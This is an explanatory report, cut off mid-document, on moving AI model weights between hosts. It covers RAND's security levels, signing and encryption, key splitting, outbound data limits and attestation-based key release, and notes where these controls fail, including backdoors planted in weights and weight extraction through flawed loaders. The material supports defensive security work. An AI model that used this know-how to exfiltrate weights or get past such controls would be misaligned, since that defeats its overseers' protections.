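# Transferring an AI Model Between Hosts: Feasibility, Safety Requirements and the Burden of Proof

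## What has to move when an AI model changes hosts

An AI model is a set of files that a suitable computer can load and run. Transferring a model means giving another computer or organisation a working copy. Developers routinely transfer models between their own data centres and, more rarely, to outsiders such as cloud companies or governments. The difficulty of a transfer depends on what has to be moved and what the new host needs to have in place.

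Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) describes one delivery of a model to an outside organization. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the American nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, with armed security and locked metal briefcases. The briefcases held the model weights of o3, then OpenAI's latest reasoning model (a model that works through intermediate steps before it answers), to be installed on a supercomputer named Venado. Scientists at Los Alamos and at two other weapons laboratories, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore, now use the model from their desktop computers much as other people use ChatGPT.

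The partners had announced the plan on 30 January 2025. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI committed to work with Microsoft and deploy "o1 or another o-series model", so the partners reached the agreement before the model was finally chosen. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) also announced that Venado would go onto a classified network, reserved for secret government work.

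Vox and Los Alamos National Laboratory date that step differently. Vox puts it in August 2025, after the installed system had served a wide range of scientific research. The laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) already described the move as under way in May. In a release of 28 August, the laboratory wrote that Venado had moved "earlier this year" and was now running o3. A move that began in May and opened the machine to weapons research in August would fit most of this, but neither source gives that account. The order matters a little because, if Vox is right, the weights stayed on the same racks while the network around them changed, and so did who could use them. Vox reports that the switch cut off a number of research projects then in progress.

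### The basic terms

RAND, an American research institute, defines a model's weights as the learnable parameters that encode its core capabilities. Training produces these parameters, so Vox's description of them as what AI systems use "to process training data" is loose. In practice, the weights are a very long list of numbers stored in files. OpenAI could carry o3 to New Mexico in a briefcase because that list is all that training leaves behind in the model itself.

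A model's parameters are useless without its architecture, the plan that determines which number multiplies what, and in what order. For example, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the French developer Mistral's model of that name has about one trillion parameters and a "mixture of experts" design, in which each step of the computation uses only four of 128 specialised sub-networks, plus one shared one. About 52 billion parameters, some 5 per cent of the total, are therefore active at a time. A host still needs all the parameters, because the next step may use any of the 128 experts.

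The serving stack is the software and hardware that use the model's weights to produce answers. At Los Alamos, the hardware is Venado, which has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, each combining a conventional processor with an AI accelerator. Safeguards are the programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, the checks on who holds an account, and the monitoring for misuse.

The host is the set of machines on which a model is stored or run, together with whoever operates them. The custodian is the person or organisation answerable for a copy of the weights, and does not have to own any machines. When a developer rents space in someone else's data centre, the data centre's operator is the host and the developer will usually be the custodian. For the copy on Venado, the announcements show that the host is the laboratory, but not who the custodian is. OpenAI promised a "careful and selective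 review of use cases", which suggests that it kept some say over how the laboratory uses the model. But a say over use is weaker than custody, and the contract is not public.

### Four different acts

People use "transfer" for at least four things, and a statement that is true of one can be false of another.

A developer can copy a model to a second host and keep the original. OpenAI did this with o3 at Los Alamos and continued serving the model to its own customers. Copying does not reduce the model's capability, because the file stays intact. But a thief could then steal the weights from either host, so both must meet the level of protection the weights require. RAND grades this protection in five security levels.

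A developer can also move a model by copying it and then deleting the original. The new host can test the copy it receives, but can't tell from it whether another copy survives in a backup on the old host's disks. To check that only one copy remains, people have to rely on the old host's records and on inspection of its machines.

Custody of a model can change while the machines stay the same. Suppose a company that rents its computers sells a model to a competitor, and the buyer takes over the lease, the administrator accounts and the encryption keys. The weights stay where they are, but a different organisation now decides who may run the model and is responsible if it leaks. This kind of transfer requires changes to contracts and passwords. A regulator might consider it the most important of the four, even though an engineer might say that nothing had happened.

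Public release means publishing the weights for anyone to download. Mistral did this with Large 4 on 29 October 2026, when it put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Mistral lists the model as "open-weight", the usual term for this. According to news.at, the licence allows further training and commercial use, but anyone who wants to offer the model to others as a service needs a separate agreement with Mistral. This legal condition applies to people who already have the files. Mistral does not vet each host before the download and has no technical means of recalling copies.

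Arguments about model transfer often blur the difference between releasing a model publicly and transferring it to one vetted host. Mistral's releases illustrate the difference. KultureGeek's *Mistral Large 4 devient téléchargeable, avec une licence encadrant les hébergeurs* reports that the company has made one version publicly downloadable but reserves a variant specialised in penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) for selected partners, who must pass checks and accept contractual commitments. The report does not make clear whether those partners receive the weights or only access over a network. KultureGeek also notes that the downloadable version is not exactly the one Mistral previewed at the beginning of the month, so a product name alone does not identify which files a transfer has to include.

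### What a working copy needs besides the weights

A host that received only the weights could not run the model. It would also need other files, services, machines and people, and of these only the files can be carried over on a drive.

| Component | What it does | What kind of thing it is |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | Files |
| Configuration | Records the architecture and the settings for loading the weights | Files |
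| Tokenizer | Turns text into tokens, the numbered pieces on which the model computes, and back again | Files and a little code |
| Inference code | Runs the computation and divides it among the chips | Files (software) |
| System prompt | Gives the model standing instructions ahead of each user's text | A file |
| Input and output classifiers | Screen requests and answers for misuse | Files, which someone must run as a service |
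| Account checks and misuse monitoring | Establish who is asking and look for patterns of abuse | Services, with people behind them |
| Accelerators | Do the arithmetic | Machines |
| Engineers and safety staff | Install, repair and watch over the system | People |

The small files cause more trouble than their size suggests. The best examples come from published models, because their makers have to write down how to run them. For Mistral Large 3, an earlier model with 675 billion parameters, Mistral recommends a serving program named vLLM, in version 1.12.0 or later, and a companion library of its own. The launch command also has to specify Mistral's own formats for the tokenizer, the configuration and the weights. According to Red Hat, a software company that distributes the same model, one reason is that Mistral's tokenizer treats special tokens differently from standard tokenizers. A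 host that paired the right weights with the wrong tokenizer would feed the model the wrong numbers, and the model would still process them.

Some of these mistakes produce an obvious error. The model card *Mistral Medium 3.5 128B NVFP4* warns of a loading error if one configuration file is missing from the weights folder. Others are harder to notice. Spheron, which sells cloud computing, cautions that outdated versions of vLLM may fail to load Mistral Large 3 "or produce incorrect outputs". A loading failure delays work by an afternoon, but a model that loads and gives slightly wrong answers can stay in use for months. Spheron has a commercial interest in readers who rent its machines, but its warning is consistent with Mistral's own version requirements.

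If the developer has never published the model, the host cannot look up any of this and depends on the developer to supply the configuration, the tokenizer and compatible inference code, or to help adapt other software to the weights. Venado would have needed some of this help because its conventional processors use the Arm design, while many servers use x86, and software compiled for one must be rebuilt to run on the other. The announcements give no detail on how OpenAI and the laboratory handled this.

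The new host's accelerators must have enough memory to hold the model's weights and must support the number format in which they are stored. Mistral states that Large 3, stored at one byte per parameter, runs on a single machine with eight NVIDIA H200 accelerators. Those eight chips have about 1.1 terabytes (TB) of memory in total, and the weights take up 0.675 TB. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 1.35 TB and no longer fit, which is consistent with the guidance in NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* that this format needs several machines.

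Newer chips can also directly use a four-bit format that older ones lack. A host with older chips can still run the four-bit version using a fallback that vLLM's *Mistral Large 3* describes, which keeps the saving in memory but not the gain in speed over the one-byte version. An imperfect hardware match therefore often means a slower model or an extra machine. A host with no suitable accelerators is in a much worse position, and nearly everyone lacks suitable accelerators for models of this size. According to news.at, all the examples on the model card of Mistral Large 4 use eight accelerators.

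The services that a developer runs around a model do not transfer with the model's files. When someone uses a model through the developer's website, the developer's computers check the account, screen the request and log the exchange. A copy on a closed network has no connection to those computers. Vox reports that Los Alamos runs its computers as a closed system, so the laboratory has to run any screening it wants on its own computers. The copy also stays as it was on the day of installation until somebody brings in a new one. Refusals that the developer trained into the model transfer with it because they are part of the weights, but separate classifiers and monitoring transfer only if someone includes them and the new host switches them on (the section on control after the transfer covers how safeguards get lost).

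A second example from government work shows how much of a deployment can consist of services and people. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI policy, describes what Anthropic supplied with Claude Gov, its model for classified networks. The model would refuse some requests, and external classifiers could block a request or flag it for later analysis. Anthropic also placed its own engineers with the customer to help with the system and keep the protections working. Mowshowitz relies partly on private sources, and his statement that Claude Gov was the only language model successfully deployed on classified networks conflicts with the laboratory's account of o3 on Venado, so his details deserve some caution. The general arrangement is still plausible, and OpenAI's plan for Los Alamos similarly promised safety consultations with researchers who hold security clearances.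 Few people presumably both know a particular model well and hold a clearance, so a developer can't supply staff for a second host as quickly as it can copy the weights, which takes minutes.

### How long the weights take to travel

The size of the weights follows from one multiplication:

size in bytes = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

If a model has 1.05 trillion parameters, in line with the "about one trillion" that news.at gives for Mistral Large 4, and each parameter is stored in one byte, its weights occupy 1.05 TB and fit on a single ordinary drive. Transferring these 8.4 trillion bits takes 14 minutes over a connection that sustains 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), a common speed inside data centres.

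Other assumptions change this figure but not its relative importance. At two bytes per parameter, the same model takes 28 minutes to transfer, and at half a byte about 7. Over a slower 1 Gbit/s line, the one-byte version takes 2 hours and 20 minutes. These calculations match practice reasonably well. Spheron puts the download time for the 675-gigabyte Mistral Large 3 at one to two hours, which corresponds to a sustained speed of 0.75 to 1.5 Gbit/s.

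OpenAI has not published the size of o3, so outsiders cannot do the same calculation for the weights in the briefcases. But o3 would have to be about a hundred times larger than the model in this example for its transfer at 10 Gbit/s to take a full day, so the size of the weights is no obstacle to a transfer. The 14 minutes do not include the time the two sides need to encrypt the files, approve the receiving machine, install the serving stack and check the result.

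## Guarding the weights in storage and on the way

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of training without paying for it. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model costs an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the architecture, but can perhaps infer it from the weights. Theft is also a public safety problem because thieves who run the model on their own machines escape the developer's monitoring and safeguards, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) points out.

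Other attackers may want to alter the weights, for example to make the model perform worse or to plant a hidden behaviour that only they can trigger. RAND's 2024 report covers only theft and copying, but RAND's later guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, also covers alteration. A transfer creates opportunities for both theft and alteration because the files leave the machines that the developer protects most carefully.

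For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They range from guessing passwords and bribing staff to soldiers seizing a data centre, as happened across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup. Some of these methods exploit cooperation between organisations. An investor working for an attacker can promote a collaboration that gives another institution legitimate access. Encryption cannot prevent this kind of theft, because the developer has unknowingly approved the access.

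### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines its security levels by the attackers that a system can probably stop. Each level includes everything that the levels below it require.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of what RAND requires for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and mass attacks aimed at nobody in particular | 128-bit encryption; a log of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Storage on servers only; 256-bit encryption; no unencrypted transport over public lines |
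| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and company insiders | A few central storage places; no direct reading of the weights, even by authorised staff; approval of every full copy by several people |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers and intelligence agencies | Physically separate storage; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, or a tamper-proof module that never outputs the weights |

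The higher levels also require independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. RAND asks for two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 it considered SL5 impossible to reach with existing means.

RAND offers these requirements as a rough guide, not a certification standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top of the scale. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, and others that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. When a company claims SL4 protection, an outsider therefore needs to know which measures it has taken.

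Later work covers different parts of the scale. *Securing the AI Lifecycle* sets out everyday controls for each phase of a model's life, such as encrypting weights in storage and in transit, and links them to the threats they reduce. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) address the top of the scale in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. Their preliminary draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and special hardware, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It also extends the goal beyond keeping weights secret to keeping them unaltered and available.

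Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and research what the field should do next. The experts ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems first in importance. They ranked confidential computing, which shields the weights from the machine's own operator while the model runs, fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. RAND had recommended both hardware measures in 2024, so the experts evidently thought much of that work was still to do. Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing, and disclose that the agenda could enlarge its market. Their examples concern testing, audits, partnerships and standards, not the two hardware measures.

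### The weaker host sets the level

Suppose a developer protects its model at SL4 and sends a copy to a host at SL2. A criminal group that could not break into the developer's data centre may now be able to steal the same weights from the host. RAND makes the general point that good security elsewhere does not help if less secure copies exist. A transfer is therefore at most as secure as the weaker of the two hosts:

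security of the model ≤ the lower of (security of the old host, security of the new host)

A second copy adds risk even when both hosts are equally secure. If each has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75 per cent. Deleting the original after the transfer removes this extra risk from then on, but the new host's weaknesses remain.

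Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, introduced in May 2025, require partners that run its models to have security controls equivalent to its own, including protections against insiders, audit logs and tests by hired attackers. RAND warns that weights are much harder to protect when the host is in a country whose intelligence services use state power against organisations within its borders.

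At SL4, RAND adds a rule that third parties must never have access to the weights. Read strictly, this rule would forbid most transfers to another organisation. Yet RAND also plans for models that a separate organisation runs on its own premises, and expects such copies at SL5 to be kept inside tamper-proof modules. The two positions are consistent if the new host can run the model but its staff cannot read the weights. The next section examines this arrangement.

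### Preparing the files

The sender first lists the files to be moved and computes a hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash regardless of the file's size. The receiver can later recompute the hashes and compare them with the sender's list to find any missing or damaged files.

The sender also needs an inventory of copies. In its full list of controls, RAND recommends a central record of the models in use and regular backups of their weights. Each backup is another copy that someone could steal, so it belongs in the record and needs the same protection as the original.

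Hashes by themselves do not stop a deliberate attacker, since someone who can replace a file on the way can usually replace its entry in the list too. To prevent this, the sender signs the list. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a common format for doing so, which the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, helped to develop. A signing program goes through the following steps:

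1. It computes the hash of every file in the bundle, which can include the weights, configuration and tokenizer.
2. It puts the hashes into one list, called a manifest.
3. It uses the sender's private key, which only the sender holds, to compute a signature over the whole manifest.
4. It stores the signature in a separate file, so the model's own files stay as they were.

Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The signature covers the whole manifest, so an attacker cannot combine new weights with an older tokenizer that the developer also signed. IBM already signs some of its Granite models this way and tells users to check that the signature belongs to a named IBM identity and that nobody has added, removed or changed a file.

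Checking the signer's identity is essential because the OMS format accepts several kinds of key, including self-signed certificates, which an attacker can make as easily as a developer can. The receiver has to get the genuine public key through a channel that the attacker does not control. A valid signature then shows who signed the files and that they have not changed since. It does not show that the model is safe, or that nobody tampered with it before the developer signed.

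Signing also leaves the files readable, so the sender has to encrypt them as well. Someone who steals an encrypted drive or records the network traffic gets nothing useful without the key. Unless the machines at either end have special hardware, encryption does not protect the weights there, because the weights must be readable for the model to run.

The key should travel by a separate route from the files so that a single theft doesn't yield both. The sender can also hash the encrypted files and send the key only after the receiver has used the hashes to confirm that the right files arrived. If the drives disappear on the way, the sender withholds the key and prepares a new delivery encrypted with a different key.

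### Approval by several people

None of these precautions stops an employee with the right permissions from sending the weights to the wrong place. RAND's SL3 therefore requires several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, to approve each full copy. They set the number of copies in advance, and no more than 20 people can make one.

Anthropic uses a related system for everyday access to its weights. An employee has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. An attacker who takes over one account or bribes one employee still needs a second person to approve the request.

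Two people can both be dishonest, or both believe the same false story. RAND points out that spies rarely need to reveal whom they work for and can invent a cause that suits the employee's own beliefs. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections are meant to cover "basic" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people without access to the systems that process the weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it for a limited time, counts as a "sophisticated" insider and falls outside the scope. The staff who carry out a transfer would normally fall into this second group, so a developer that relies on ASL-3 needs further checks on them.

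One further check is to split the decryption key among several people. In a 3-of-5 split, five people each hold a share, and any three of them can rebuild the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the usual method in 1979. The key is a number *s*. A computer chooses two more numbers, *a* and *b*, at random and gives person *x* the share

f(x) = s + ax + bx² (mod p)

where "mod *p*" means the remainder after division by a prime number *p*. Real systems use an enormous prime, but 17 is enough to show the principle. If *s* is 7, *a* is 4 and *b* is 1, the five shares are 12, 2, 11, 5 and 1.

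Any three shares determine the curve and therefore the key. Holders 1, 2 and 3 can compute 3 × 12 − 3 × 2 + 11 = 41, and dividing by 17 leaves the key, 7, as the remainder. Holders 1 and 2 can compute only 30 + *y*, where *y* is the missing third share. Because *y* is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 16, the key is too, so the two holders learn nothing about it. If any two of the five shares are lost, the other three holders can still rebuild the key.

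For a transfer, the developer might hold two shares, the host two and an independent party one. The host then couldn't open the files without somebody outside its organisation, and a spy would have to win over three people in at least two organisations. If three shares are lost, nobody can decrypt that delivery, which is tolerable as long as the developer still has the original. The main weakness is that once three holders combine their shares, the complete key exists on one machine, and whoever controls that machine can copy it.

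### Outbound limits and the exception a transfer needs

A developer can also limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) gives the reasoning: if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. For the example model of 1.05 TB and a limit of 10 GB a day, the time needed to copy the weights is

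1,050 GB ÷ 10 GB per day = 105 days

This gives the developer more than three months to notice the theft. In practice the margin is smaller, because a thief may not need every bit. RAND notes that models still perform decently at four bits per parameter. This model is stored at one byte per parameter, so a four-bit copy would be half the size and take 52.5 days to steal. RAND adds that a quarter of the weights of a mixture-of-experts model might give a thief dangerous capabilities, and a quarter of the four-bit copy would take 13 days. It therefore advises developers to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are.

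RAND's suggested limits are much tighter than the one in the example. At SL4, it proposes limiting the data that leaves in a year to about 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For this model that would be 52.5 GB a year, or 144 MB a day, about one seventieth of 10 GB.

Developers have published little detail about their limits on outbound traffic. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had put "preliminary" controls in place, but gave no figure. It expects eventually to set the limits so low that a thief who had broken into much of its network would still find it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed. It also thinks it may one day have to keep weights on air-gapped networks. It says the controls have so far forced it to understand how data leaves its systems, which helps it detect attacks.

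The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about such limits. Supporters considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while critics thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate users. How much a limit disrupts normal use depends on what the machines do. A limit of 10 GB a day allows about 1.7 billion English words, at six characters per word, which is plenty for a research group but could be too little for a popular public service. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* offers a partial remedy, which is to compress the answers. Text compresses far better than weights generally do, so the developer can then set a lower limit without denying anyone service.

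A legitimate transfer conflicts with the limit. The new host does not want to wait 105 days for files that a 10 Gbit/s line could deliver in 14 minutes, but in monitoring software, a transfer that fast looks just like the theft the limit exists to prevent. Somebody has to grant an exception, and an attacker already inside the network could wait for one or invent a reason for a transfer.

The exception should therefore be as narrow as the task allows. It should meet RAND's requirements for full copies, which are several approvers, a fixed number of copies, and monitoring and recording of the whole process. Given the purpose of the limit, the exception should also apply only to encrypted files on the signed manifest and to one destination, and it should end automatically after a set time. Staff should compare the amount of data that left with the total size of the files, because a significant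 surplus would mean something else had gone out with them. Afterwards, they should test that the normal limit is working again.

At SL4 the limit is part of the hardware, for example a cable that can carry only so much data, so staff cannot lift it by changing a setting. They would have to install a faster line and remember to remove it afterward. Thiergart and colleagues instead leave the limit in place and require anything too large for it to travel on encrypted physical media.

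### Network or courier

Speed is rarely the deciding factor between the two. A courier who delivers 1.05 TB in 24 hours matches a steady connection of 97 Mbit/s, about a hundred times slower than the 10 Gbit/s line, but a day's delay hardly matters for a single delivery. Delays are a serious problem if two sites must constantly exchange large files, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rule could make it infeasible to train one model across distant data centres.

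A network transfer needs no travelling staff, and both ends can record it automatically. But both hosts need a connection that can carry the weights, and an attacker may be able to use it too. Outsiders can also intercept the encrypted traffic and keep it in case they obtain the key later. For links between SL5 sites, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. They leave open whether this would keep out the most capable states over long distances.

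A courier needs no such connection and is the obvious choice for an air-gapped host, which may be why OpenAI's weights reached Los Alamos in locked briefcases. But the drives then spend hours or days outside any secure building. RAND describes states gaining access to devices at airports, often under the pretext of a security check, and capable attackers reaching devices left in hotel rooms. Even an encrypted device may be vulnerable if a hidden camera records the password, but a courier who does not know the key cannot reveal it to a camera or under threat.

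In 2024, RAND recommended stricter rules for SL5 than Thiergart and colleagues do now. Under RAND's rules, ordinary storage devices leaving the isolated network could hold at most 1% of the weights, and the full weights could leave only inside a tamper-proof module. That module is still on Gekker and colleagues' agenda, so encrypted drives are the more realistic option for now.

For two connected hosts at SL2 or SL3, a network transfer is probably the better choice, because RAND accepts encrypted transport at those levels and a courier would add different risks. The case for a courier is strong at SL4, where a hardware limit impedes a network transfer, and at SL5.

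### Custody on the way and checks on arrival

Whoever takes over the drives should sign for them and record the time and the seal numbers. This log shows who was responsible for the drives at each point and gives investigators a place to start if a seal is broken. For a network transfer, the sending and receiving machines' records serve the same purpose. A log is useful only if a thief cannot rewrite it. At SL2, RAND asks for logs that people can add to but not edit, and at SL4 for hardware that enforces this, such as a one-way connection to a separate network. A log cannot prevent theft, and someone who copies a drive without disturbing the seal may leave nothing to record, so encryption still has to protect the weights.

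On arrival, the receiver checks the seals, decrypts the files, recomputes every hash and verifies the signature on the manifest. If everything matches, the host has exactly the files that the developer signed. The model may still behave differently on other hardware, and only behavioural tests can show whether it does.

The receiver should carry out these checks on a quarantined machine with no path to the rest of its network, because the drive itself can carry an attack. RAND reports that a USB device found in a car park at a base in the Middle East infected US Department of Defense computers in 2008, and that a $180 cable can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Some model file formats can also run hidden programs as soon as they are loaded. Thiergart and colleagues require a similar quarantine for all data entering an SL5 network from outside, until both automated tools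 and people have reviewed it.

Quarantine can catch malicious software on the drive or in the files, but it is much less useful against harmful behaviour trained into the weights. Thiergart and colleagues concede that current methods for finding adversarial content in incoming data are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and behaviour hidden in a trillion parameters is unlikely to be easier to find. To avoid such behaviour, the receiver still depends on the developer's honesty and on how well the developer guarded the weights before signing them.

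## Releasing the weights only to an approved machine

Anyone who controls an ordinary computer running a model can copy the model, because its weights have to be readable while it runs. Methods for computing on data that stays encrypted are still too immature for AI models at this scale, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). A sender that wants another party to run the weights without reading them therefore has to give the decryption key to a program and keep it from people with access to the machine.

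Confidential computing makes this possible with a trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area of a computer. The processor shields the memory inside it from every other program on the machine, including the operating system, and disables the debugging tools engineers normally use to inspect a running program. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has started.

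### The release of the key, step by step

As in any encrypted delivery, the weights and their key are sent separately. The sender can deliver the encrypted weights in advance, and the following steps then determine who gets the 32-byte key.

1. The sender and the host agree on the program that will load and run the model. The sender puts the program's measurement on a list of approved measurements. A measurement is a hash of the program and of the system software that starts before it.
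2. The host copies the encrypted weights to its machine and starts the program in a trusted execution environment.
3. The program asks a key-release authority for the key. The authority can be the sender or a third party that the sender trusts. It replies with a challenge, a random number that it uses only once.
4. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement, the challenge and the public key.
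5. The authority checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip whose certificate the maker has not revoked, that the challenge is the one it has just sent, and that the measurement is on the list.
6. If every check succeeds, the authority encrypts the weight key with the program's public key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
7. The program opens the message with its private key, which never leaves protected memory, and decrypts the weights there.
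8. After a set time the permission expires. The program has to pass the check again, or stop serving and erase the key.

With *m* for the measurement, *c* for the challenge, *pk* for the public key and *K* for the weight key, the exchange comes down to two messages:

report = Sign_chip(m, c, pk)

reply = Encrypt_pk(K), if the signature is valid, *c* is fresh and *m* is on the list

Each item in the report prevents a different trick. Without the challenge, a host could save a report from the approved program and resend it while running its own program. Without the public key, it could run the approved program on one machine, forward that machine's report and collect the key on another. Without the measurement, the authority would know that the chip was genuine but not which program it was running.

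*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026) describes a small version of this built on real hardware. The system protects a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a public model, and runs the whole computation on an Intel processor without accelerators. The adapter's owner and the client each check the machine before sending it anything. When the researchers altered the application or its start-up settings, the checks failed before either side released a secret. The program loads exactly the bytes it verified, so nobody can swap a file between the check and its use.

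The outcome of their experiment also depended on what the sender was willing to accept. The cloud platform they used reported that its security components were out of date, a status that a strict policy would have rejected. They configured their policy to accept it and went ahead. A sender may face the same choice in a real transfer while a customer is waiting.

### The program and the key service

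Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs describe in detail how to build the program that runs in the protected area. It is a generic loader that fetches the encrypted weights, obtains the key and answers requests. The loader contains no secrets of its own and should do nothing else with the weights, so the sender and the host can review it once and use it for many models.

Both sides need access to the loader's source code. If the loader had a hidden function for exporting the weights and the sender approved its measurement, it would pass attestation every time. Even a careful review of the source code isn't enough, because the machine runs a compiled version and whoever compiled it could have added something. One remedy is a reproducible build, in which one side compiles the code and publishes the result, the other compiles the same code independently, and the two compare their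 files. If the files are identical, neither side has added anything.

The sender also has to decide where to keep the key service, the system that holds the weight key and carries out the checks. Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places:

| Location of the key service | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The host's cloud, in an account belonging to the sender | Easiest to set up, often with built-in support for attestation | The cloud company, or a thief who takes over the account, could change the policy and decrypt the weights |
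| A machine belonging to the sender | The host cannot change the policy | The sender has to build and secure the service itself and connect it over an outside network |
| Inside the trusted execution environment | The key never leaves protected memory | Difficult to build, partly because some protected environments have no permanent storage |

The first option is weak for a transfer to another organisation because the sender wants to keep the key from the host. The sender's own machine is the natural choice at lower security levels. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively mandating the third option.

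The sender can reduce the risk further by keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a machine needs the key. The sender should also log every release of the key. An air-gapped host can't reach a key service on the sender's premises, so the sender would have to install one inside the closed network and find someone to run it.

### What each party must trust

NVIDIA has published a reference design that assigns a role to each organisation involved. The table summarises the main roles in NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*.

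| Party | What it controls | What the others trust it to do | What it should not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider (the sender) | Weights, contents of the protected program, release policy | Define the approved software | Access to the customer's systems, stored data or logs |
| Platform operator (the host) | Machines, firmware, network, power | Start the software correctly and keep it running | Readable weights, keys or protected memory |
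| Data owner (the customer) | Inputs, permitted users, storage of records | Decide which data may enter | Readable weights or keys |
| Key-release authority | Approved measurements, key service | Apply the policy and record each release | Administration of the host's machines |
| Supplier of the protection software | Start-up and attestation software | Measure correctly and fix flaws | The weight key, unless it also runs the key service |

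In a transfer, the host and the customer may be the same organisation. The sender then no longer has to trust that organisation's administrators with the weights, but must trust the chip maker, the loader and the authority. A dishonest administrator at the authority could approve any machine, and NVIDIA lists this among the threats its design does not stop. Several people could share the approval decision, as they can share a split key.

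The host also takes a risk, because it cannot look inside the sender's sealed program while it runs. NVIDIA lists a malicious program from the model provider among the threats that remain. The host still controls the network, so it can restrict where the program sends data, and it can switch the machine off at any time.

NVIDIA differs from Pattern Labs and Anthropic on how much of each other's code the parties need to see. NVIDIA considers signed files, measured builds, agreed network paths and logging rules usually enough, though high-assurance deployments may also need source review or an outside audit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to be able to audit the program. For valuable weights moving between organisations that have little reason to trust each other, the stricter rule is probably worth the extra work, especially since the loader contains nothing secret.

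### The Weight Custody Manifest

These designs leave the format of the release policy to each sender and host. OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, proposed a common format in September 2026. Its Weight Custody Manifest is a file that identifies a set of weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence required to unlock them. The model's builder and its custodian both sign the file. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes the proposal in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

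The key release follows the steps above, including the single-use challenge and the temporary public key. The manifest can also refer to an OpenSSF signature, so a host can check who published the weights as well as which software may run them. The authority has to know in advance which manifests to trust. Otherwise a host could write a lenient policy, sign it with its own keys and present it with its request.

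The specification requires the program to renew its permission at set intervals, and to stop serving and erase its key if a renewal fails. Siddique cautions that the reference code's record of erasing the key doesn't prove that a production machine has removed it from memory. Whoever deploys the system has to connect the renewal to the serving software and to a reliable clock.

OPAQUE has published the specification as a pre-1.0 developer preview. Its public demonstration releases a placeholder key if the measurement is approved and withholds it if the measurement has changed. The demonstration uses synthetic attestation evidence and no protected hardware, and it loads no weights. The 91 public test cases also use synthetic certificates and omit the cryptographic check of the accelerators. Siddique calls them a self-test, not an independent certification.

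OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds, according to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). That would be better evidence, but the claim comes from the vendor. For now, a sender could use the manifest as a template for its agreement with a host, but would still have to test the whole system on the machines that will hold the weights.

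### Approved software under an untrusted operator

Attestation establishes which software a machine has started, but not that the software is free of flaws or that the operator will use it well. In Siddique's example, an approved application with an export function still has that function after attestation. An ordinary programming error can also expose the weights if it lets someone outside the protected area read its memory.

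The sender has to remove a loader version's measurement from the approved list as soon as it learns of a serious flaw in that version. Otherwise, the host can start the old version again, even after the sender has supplied a fixed one, receive the key and use the flaw to extract the weights. Removal prevents further releases of the key to that version but doesn't recover a key or weights that somebody has already copied. The section on control after the transfer covers how far the sender can use the power to remove measurements to control a recipient.

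The operator can also misuse the model without seeing the weights. It can get answers to harmful requests unless the approved software blocks them. It can also collect many answers and use them to train an imitation of the model. Li and colleagues exclude this last threat from their design because an imitator needs only legitimate outputs.

A measurement also doesn't show whether the model inside gives the right answers. Researchers have proposed Attestable Audits, which use the same kind of hardware to prove that a particular model was run on a particular test. The next section covers these audits and other checks on the arriving model.

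### Accelerators and models on many machines

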